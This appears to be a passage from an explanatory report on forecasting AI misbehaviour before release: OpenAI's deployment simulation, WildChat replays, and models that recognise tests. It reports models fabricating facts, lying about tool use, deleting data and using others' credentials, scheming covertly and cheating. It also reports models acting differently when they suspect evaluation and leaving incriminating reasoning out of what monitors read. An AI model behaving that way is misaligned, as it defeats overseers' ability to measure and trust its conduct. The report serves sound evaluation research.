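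Reweighting and the judge-error correction both assume that "harmful" has a single meaning, so neither can resolve differences between countries' standards. Testers could apply one standard everywhere, which allows comparisons between languages but may ignore local law. They could instead apply each country's own standard, which is more relevant to the people who live there, but then a difference between two countries may reflect their laws rather than the model. If testers report results in a table by language, they would need to state in each row which standard the annotators used.

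American law, South Korean law and an international convention all prohibit biological weapons, so a combined rate for answers that help people make them has a fairly clear meaning. But copyright and privacy rules differ much more between countries, and those two categories made up more than a third of the prompts in the joint exercise.

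## Forecasting misbehaviour rates from past user conversations

Researchers chose the prompts in the multilingual tests, so the scores do not show how often real users ask for anything similar. A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model on what past users typed before releasing it. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a method for doing this, which it called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results.

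OpenAI's usual pre-release tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. They can expose a weakness, but the failure rates on them are far from the rates users experience. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the challenging prompts on hate. In ordinary use, hateful content appeared in 0.038% of its replies, about 400 times less often.

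### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in software that resembles the live product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
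4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for a judge model. The judge then labels each reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the messages are a random sample, each kind of conversation appears about as often as it does in deployment. Reweighting, by contrast, requires someone to define the conditions and look up each one's share. Replayed conversations also resemble ordinary use, so they give the model few cues that it is being tested.

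### Which conversations OpenAI used

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer.

| Model | Dates of conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
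| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour tracked, eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing web search results.

Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so four releases gave three sets of forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

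The sample leaves out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (the interface that other companies' software uses), the coding agent Codex, OpenAI employees, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The real rates after release are measured on the same filtered traffic, so a forecast that matches them is evidence of accuracy only for that traffic.

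### Whether a problem will grow or shrink

Simulation and the Challenging Prompts can both predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. They share nine content categories, which gives 27 cases across the three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

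Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Without the ties, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. Simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two.

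In the other 14 cases, where the real rate changed less, simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times. Mistakes about small changes matter less, but before release a developer has only the forecasts to indicate which categories will change a lot. When simulation forecast a large change, it was usually worth taking seriously. Going by the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues published, simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

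### How close the forecast rates were

Across all three releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

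| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became about three times as common with the new model, and the simulation had predicted almost exactly that increase.

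The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Sampling error can't explain an error that large. If the researchers replayed about 200,000 conversations, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean about three flagged replies, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000.

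The simplest alternative to simulation is to assume that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues registered a test of whether their GPT-5.4 forecasts were better than this, and found no evidence that they were (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on how improbable the observed count was under each forecast, and common misbehaviours affect it most. Without the fabricated facts category, the average would have favoured simulation.

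Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This fairly describes where the method helps, but the comparison favours simulation because assuming no change is, by definition, least accurate for the categories that changed most.

The reported correlation between forecast and real rates is also strong over the three releases (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Much of this correlation comes from lasting differences between categories, since models fabricate facts far more often than they praise extremists. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

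The researchers are unusually open about their corrections. The comparison with no change had a p-value of 0.64 with the forecasts registered before release and 0.20 with the revised ones. They then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had favoured their method. Correcting this raised the p-value to 0.66. In the comparison with the Challenging Prompts, the p-values were 0.13, 0.006 and, after another correction, 0.047. The researchers do not treat the last value as confirmation because they made these corrections after seeing the real rates.

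### A changed mix or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people start having different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate these causes after the release, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. The model and the conversations then match real use, so any remaining difference from the observed misbehaviour rate comes mainly from the simulation.

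The two errors multiply to give the whole:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first fraction is the error from the changed mix, and the second is the error from the simulated environment. If one error raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they partly cancel.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore made the forecast for calculator hacking too low by a factor of at least 8.

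Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search in April returns different pages from the same search in January. Calculator hacking, a form of browser misuse, may be especially sensitive to how the browser behaves.

Reweighting could not have fixed these errors, because it corrects only the mix of conversations. Even if OpenAI had known exactly what people would type to GPT-5.4, its forecast for calculator hacking would still have been far too low.

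The split also bears on Mukundan and colleagues' objection that past conversations are a poor guide to future ones because what people type depends on how the model replies. The mix of conversations changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but this changed no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for a modest update to a familiar product, but Williams and colleagues caution that it is no evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which people may use in new ways.

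### School terms, countries and the choice of dates

Forecasters must also decide how far back to sample. A long window covers more kinds of use and is less affected by an unusual season, while conversations from the latest weeks better represent the people who will use the new model. Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later concluded that recent data might have been better. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of that variation.

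Chatbot use follows the school year. In the United States, OpenAI counts more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and a little over 180 million in summer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) shows the same pattern in a sample of only 36 American undergraduates, whose complete chat histories show less activity during the spring break, the summer and the December holidays.

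The mix of conversations changes too. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. Students in some countries were on holiday during the second sample. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the share fell by 12 percentage points in those countries and by 5 where schools were open. The 7-point difference is a rough estimate of the holidays' effect. The 5-point fall must have another cause, possibly the arrival of many casual users around then.

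OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a seasonal mismatch. The conversations used for the forecasts came from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays, while the real rates came from two weeks in March. Conversations from the previous March would have matched the season better, but they would have reflected the users and product of a year earlier.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model fabricates facts in 600 of every 100,000 replies about coursework and 200 of every 100,000 others. If coursework's share falls from 19% to 12%, the overall rate falls from 276 to 248 per 100,000. That is a change of only about 10%, despite the threefold difference between the two kinds of conversation, and it is small compared with the errors in OpenAI's forecasts. The rate of a misbehaviour that occurred almost entirely in coursework would fall by more than a third.

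Published figures by country mostly measure how much people use chatbots, with less detail on what they ask. In September 2025 Anthropic estimated that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the size of the working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. If use in India caught up, the mix of languages and subjects across conversations would probably change, and a forecast based on past conversations would miss that change.

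### Single replies, rare failures and OpenAI's own graders

The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so the earlier replies come from the old model and the user's response to the new reply is unknown. This limitation might matter most for harms that build up over a conversation, such as emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

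OpenAI does not expect forecasts from past conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, yet it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Testers still need prompts chosen for their difficulty to find such failures.

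The audit for unfamiliar problems has had only one success so far, and that was in retrospect. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. They knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so it is unknown how often the audit would miss one.

All the labels came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the judge's mistakes. Suppose the true rate of some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It would then report about 20 per 100,000 both in the simulation and in real use, so the forecast would look perfect even though both figures were double the true rate. People would have to read a large number of replies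 to check this, because errors that rare don't show up in a few hundred labels.

When checking for dishonest conduct, the judge also reads the model's written reasoning, but this reasoning may become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Simulating coding agents

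Agents such as Codex make the environment problem harder, because a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the response to each action, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees.

A model judged the simulations' realism by trying to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. If the simulations were perfect, it would choose wrongly 50% of the time. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator, and 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

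OpenAI repeated the exercise for Astra on 54,218 internal tasks. The simulated runs were mistaken for real ones 42.6% of the time, somewhat less often than in the earlier study. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, so some of it could arise because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about use by its employees, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

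### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't read ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

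Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. So WildChat contains some information about current risks, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covers five models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in tests using WildChat at about the rate seen in real use, although WildChat's 2023 conversations could not have contained it. But errors varied widely, with 95% of predictions falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest.

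The age and brevity of the conversations probably explain part of this. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Use has also changed since the conversations took place. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) follows Australian users of WildChat into 2025. Writing tasks often made up a third to a half of their monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024, and personal and reflective conversations later became more common.

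Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average error for dishonest conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for one category, concealed uncertainty.

WildChat is public, so anyone can replay its conversations with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies and 10,000 prompts, and used an OpenAI model to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI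 model, so this check would not have revealed a bias that both judges share.

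## Models that recognise they are being tested

Replayed conversations look like ordinary use, but most safety tests don't. A model may recognise a test from an exam-style question, made-up data or an obstacle that looks planted. If it then behaves differently, the measured rate applies to a situation that users seldom create. Volkswagen's engineers wrote its test-detecting software on purpose, but a model's ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, can grow without anyone intending it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that a related habit increased while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable. It calls this habit metagaming, meaning that a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it instead of about the task.

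### How recognition biases a measured rate

The rate that testers measure is a weighted sum of two rates:

measured rate = (share of runs taken for a test) × (rate in those runs) + (share of other runs) × (rate in the others)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it thinks it is in a test and in 1% of runs otherwise. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test.

| | Share taken for a test | Added by those runs | Added by other runs | Misbehaviour rate |
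|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 99% | 0.099 pp | 0.010 pp | 0.109% |
| Real use | 5% | 0.005 pp | 0.950 pp | 0.955% |

Misbehaviour is almost nine times as common in real use as in the test. As with the delivery robot, a larger test would not close this gap. Even with a million runs, the 95% interval around the test rate would be 0.103% to 0.115%.

Subtracting one row from the other gives the bias:

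test rate − rate in use = (share recognised in tests − share taken for tests in use) × (rate when recognised − rate otherwise)

In the example this is 0.94 × (−0.9 pp), or about −0.85 pp. The bias disappears if either bracket is zero, so testers can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or developers can try to make the model behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model misbehaves more when it recognises a test, the bias is positive and the test overstates the risk.

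Testers can conclude very little from the 0.109% unless they know how the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. If all of the misbehaviour came from the 1% of runs that the model did not recognise as tests, the rate in those runs would be 10.9% and the rate in use about 10.4%. If none of it did, the rate in use would be below 0.01%. If the model had recognised every run, the same result would be consistent with a rate in use as high as 95%.

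In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove that an average score cannot reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. A model that always shows some behaviour in tests and never in use scores 50% over an equal mix of the two settings, and so does a model that shows it half the time in both. Vishwarupe and colleagues also give a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a safety limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which exceeds the limit.

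### How often GPT-5.2 recognised tests

The 99% and 5% in the invented example are close to real measurements. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployment, and traditional tests of safety and ability. They measured recognition in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and classified it as real use or a test. A monitor checked whether the original model's reasoning stated that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming.

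| | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

On all three measures, simulated deployment was much closer to real use than the safety tests were. If the classifier's figures are the right inputs to the formula, the invented model's bias in simulated deployment would be about 0.002 percentage points.

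However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations here. A new model would be continuing a conversation that its predecessor had begun, and might detect the difference. The classifier also seems to have relied heavily on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Those cues are easy to remove, but a low recognition rate without them might not last once models learn to detect subtler ones.

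The classifier's 99% also measures ability. It shows that GPT-5.2 could tell a test from real use when asked, but it doesn't show that the model was considering whether it was being tested while it worked. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking may even prompt the recognition.

The size of the bias depends heavily on how recognition is measured. If the invented example uses the stated rates of recognition, 26.8% for the scheming tests and 0.018% for real use, the misbehaviour rate is 0.76% in the test and 1.00% in use. The test then understates misbehaviour by about a quarter instead of by a factor of nine. The true share of recognised runs probably lies between the share the model states and the share it can detect when asked, which is a very wide range.

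### Recognition that a model does not state

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could detect such signs. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of runs of a destructive coding test, and in under 1% of real conversations. Both test figures are well above the rate of about 9% at which Claude Opus 4.7 stated its awareness in one alignment test, but the comparison is loose because the tests differ.

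When a model recognises tests silently, testers can't exclude those runs and calculate the misbehaviour rate from the rest. If they could, a test of a million runs would leave 10,000 that the invented model failed to recognise, and it would misbehave in about 100 of those. That would give the correct rate of 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

But suppose the model mentions only half of the tests that it recognises. Excluding the runs where it states a suspicion leaves 505,000, including 495,000 that it silently recognised as tests. The misbehaviour rate across all the remaining runs is 0.118%, barely higher than before. A monitor that misses half of the recognised tests therefore leaves nearly all of the bias in place.

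*where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, describes an Anthropic model, Mythos, that adjusted its behaviour in tests without any trace of this in its written reasoning. The overview also describes how METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main concern about the alignment tests was evaluation awareness, and METR rated the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

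### Real use that a model takes for a test

Models also sometimes mistake real conversations for tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations this way. According to Williams and colleagues' informal reading, these largely involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Needham and colleagues found the same tendency across nine models in an earlier experiment. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* (2025) reports that they showed the models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where human reviewers scored 0.996. All nine models classified transcripts as tests too often.

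False alarms matter more outside such an experiment, because tests are a tiny share of a popular model's conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a classifier with GPT-5.2's error rates would be wrong on 98% of the conversations it labelled as tests.

These mistakes bring the misbehaviour rates in testing and in use closer together. If the invented model mistook 23.5% of real use for a test instead of 5%, its misbehaviour rate in use would fall from 0.96% to 0.79%. The benefit is doubtful because it depends on the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and some models behave worse.

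### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

A correlation between recognising a test and behaving well could have another cause. The most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the ones where the right choice is most obvious. To rule this out, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same.

In work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, altered a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. Because these changes had opposite effects, it is less likely that altering the reasoning simply made the model erratic.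 The results are good evidence that recognising the test lowered the measured rate of covert behaviour in those tests. The size of the effect could be quite different in other models or for other kinds of misbehaviour.

The same project trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests more often. Suppose training only raises the share of tests that a model recognises, from 50% to 90%. Using the formula with the invented rates, measured misbehaviour drops by about two-thirds, from 0.55% to 0.19%, while users see no improvement.

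Telling a model about the test has had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong forum writer peralice (2026), used a honeypot, which is a task that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

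peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from one sentence and one task, and peralice picked that sentence because it had made the most difference in earlier experiments. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 in general. If that is right, the honeypots made the difference between the two models look larger than it was.

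### When models behave worse in the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined whether six models respected warnings that they came across during long tasks. They compared a safety test with similar situations in real use. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) compares a test with real situations taken from anonymised records of the coding agent Codex. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use.

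The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. Overall, they succeeded in 46.1% of test runs. The rate was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads, so a model that mistakes a genuine warning for an injected instruction has a reason to ignore it.

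Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate. Naming the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it.

This is the best evidence that recognition need not change behaviour, but the models already mentioned the evaluation in most test runs and may have silently recognised it in others. Telling them they were being tested could change their belief only in the remaining runs, so a real effect of recognition might have been too small to detect. Fable 5.1 may also have recognised the honeypot before anyone added the sentence. Suppressing the belief, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, is more informative when most models already hold it.

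The two-part formula is also too simple for these results. A better version has a term for each thing that the model might believe:

measured rate = Σ (share of runs with that belief) × (rate under that belief)

The calculation is the same as for the delivery robot, with the model's beliefs about whether it is being tested in place of the weather. Testers could therefore raise a model's score just by making the purpose of a test clearer, without making the model any safer. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real situations only approximately, and their sample was small, with six models from one company, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

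### Reporting the effect as well as the awareness

Developers have begun to publish how often their models recognise tests, but the bias in the results also depends on how much the models' behaviour changes when they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this objection to the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

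As cheema notes, this doesn't show whether the model's choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43% could mean that the audit missed serious misbehaviour, or that the model was more careless when it suspected a test than it would be with real users.

A stable test score can be ambiguous for the same reason. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment got worse. That follows if these models behave better when they recognise a test and the newer one recognised more of the tests. Its measured misbehaviour should then have fallen, so if it stayed level, the model must have behaved worse when it recognised a test, when it didn't, or both. If the models instead behave worse when they recognise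 a test, the same scores would suggest that alignment improved.

### Realistic scenarios

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) surveys remedies, including making tests resemble deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested.

With realistic tests, testers don't need to know how recognition affects behaviour. If a model is equally likely to suspect a test during testing and deployment, the bias formula gives zero whatever the effect of that suspicion. Anthropic has started to build scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026).

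Dangerous situations are harder to make realistic. Few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so testers have to invent a scenario that does, and the rarer the opportunity is in real life, the more suspicious the scenario may look to the model.

Test scenarios can also become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested can make tests either overstate or understate misbehaviour in real use. Infobae reported that more capable models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses and synthetic data. The warning also applies to simulations based on real conversations. GPT-5.2's 5.12% is therefore weak evidence of how often a later model would recognise the same simulation.

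### Suppressing recognition

Suppression, by contrast, leaves the scenario as it is. If it worked perfectly, testers would measure how often the model misbehaves when it does not take the situation for a test, which is 1% in the invented example. They could then estimate the misbehaviour rate in deployment by combining this rate with the rate in runs the model recognises as tests, weighted by the share of real use that the model takes for a test.

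It is hard to confirm that a model has completely stopped recognising tests. If testers remove only its stated reasoning about being tested, the model may still recognise the test without saying so. Suppose the invented model stops mentioning the test but still recognises it in 60% of runs. Testers would measure a rate of 0.46%, which is much closer to the rate in use than 0.11% but still less than half of it. The correction would look complete because the model no longer mentions the test. Checking for internal signals of recognition would help, though a probe can miss them too.

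Suppression may also change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. If misbehaviour rises afterwards, the model may have stopped suspecting a test, or the change may have damaged its judgement. Testers can compare the increase with the effect of an unrelated change of similar strength. If both changes raise misbehaviour by the same amount, the increase is poor evidence that the model was behaving better because it suspected a test. Even a result without this problem applies to a modified model, while users will talk to the unmodified one.

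### Evidence from use and from audits

According to Kumari, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The company also thinks a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. It therefore plans to keep using evidence that doesn't rely on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

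OpenAI's December publication describes a similar combination. Static tests, which use a fixed set of tasks, are useful for comparing models and spotting regressions, but they can be unreliable when models reason about how they are scored. OpenAI also observes models during training and in use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures.

Those audits have found models fabricating records and using credentials that were not theirs, according to Infobae. Even if a model suspected a test, such a failure shows that it can behave that way. But the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not measure how often a problem occurs in real use, as RBC-Ukraine noted in its account of the publication.

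Monitoring a deployed model measures how often a behaviour occurs in actual use. If monitoring covers all use in the same way, the recorded rate already includes the effect of whatever the model believes about its situation, so the result doesn't need to be carried over to another setting. The judge model can still make errors, and monitoring begins only once the model is in use. Anthropic adds that models may understand their monitoring better than its researchers think. If a company monitors only part of its traffic and the model behaves differently there, the recorded rate has the same bias as a test result.

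## How to report uncertainty across conditions

How far a pre-release safety claim can extend beyond the test conditions depends on what its authors are willing to assume. An interval for a single condition requires few assumptions, but a forecast for a city where a robotaxi has never driven requires assuming that the city resembles the ones where it already operates. A range that requires no assumptions about an untested condition is safer, but it may be too wide to help anyone decide.

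### An interval for one condition

The delivery robot's interval came from the standard formula

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

where n is the number of trials. The formula is accurate when a test produces plenty of failures and plenty of successes, but it breaks down when failures are few. If the robot completes 100 trips without a failure, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though 100 trips had proved it perfect.

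The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, and it calculates the standard error from the true rate. With z = 1.96, the formula is

(rate + z²/2n ± z × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 failures in 100 trips, this gives 0% to 3.7%.

The AAIMES Network, the group of government institutes that ran the multilingual exercise, wants almost all evaluations to report confidence intervals. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%. That interval matches the Wilson formula, while the simpler normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.

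### Related test items

Both formulas treat every trial as independent. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests, each worded in ten ways, and a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 50 of the 1,000 prompts. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.69 percentage points. But a chatbot that answers one wording of a request will often answer the others too.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. For each request, the testers take the number of unsafe answers, subtract the number expected at the average rate (here 0.5) and square the result. They add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of answers:

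clustered standard error = √(Σ (failures in cluster − average rate × cluster size)²) / n

When 100 requests are each tested in ten wordings and 50 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe, the measured rate is 5%, but its uncertainty depends on how the unsafe answers are spread across requests. If they came from five requests that failed in all ten wordings, the standard error is √(5 × 9.5² + 95 × 0.5²) / 1,000, or about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is 0.7% to 9.3%. If they came from 50 requests that each failed once, the standard error is 0.5 points and the interval is 4.0% to 6.0%.

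Testers can estimate the effect of clustering before they collect data. If each cluster has m items and the correlation between items in the same cluster is ρ, clustering multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten wordings per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error nearly doubles.

Choosing the clusters takes judgement. For Waymo's construction-zone incidents, for example, analysts might treat all the cars that failed on the same day as one cluster. The method also needs a fair number of clusters, because a standard error calculated from only four or five is unreliable.

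### When a test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

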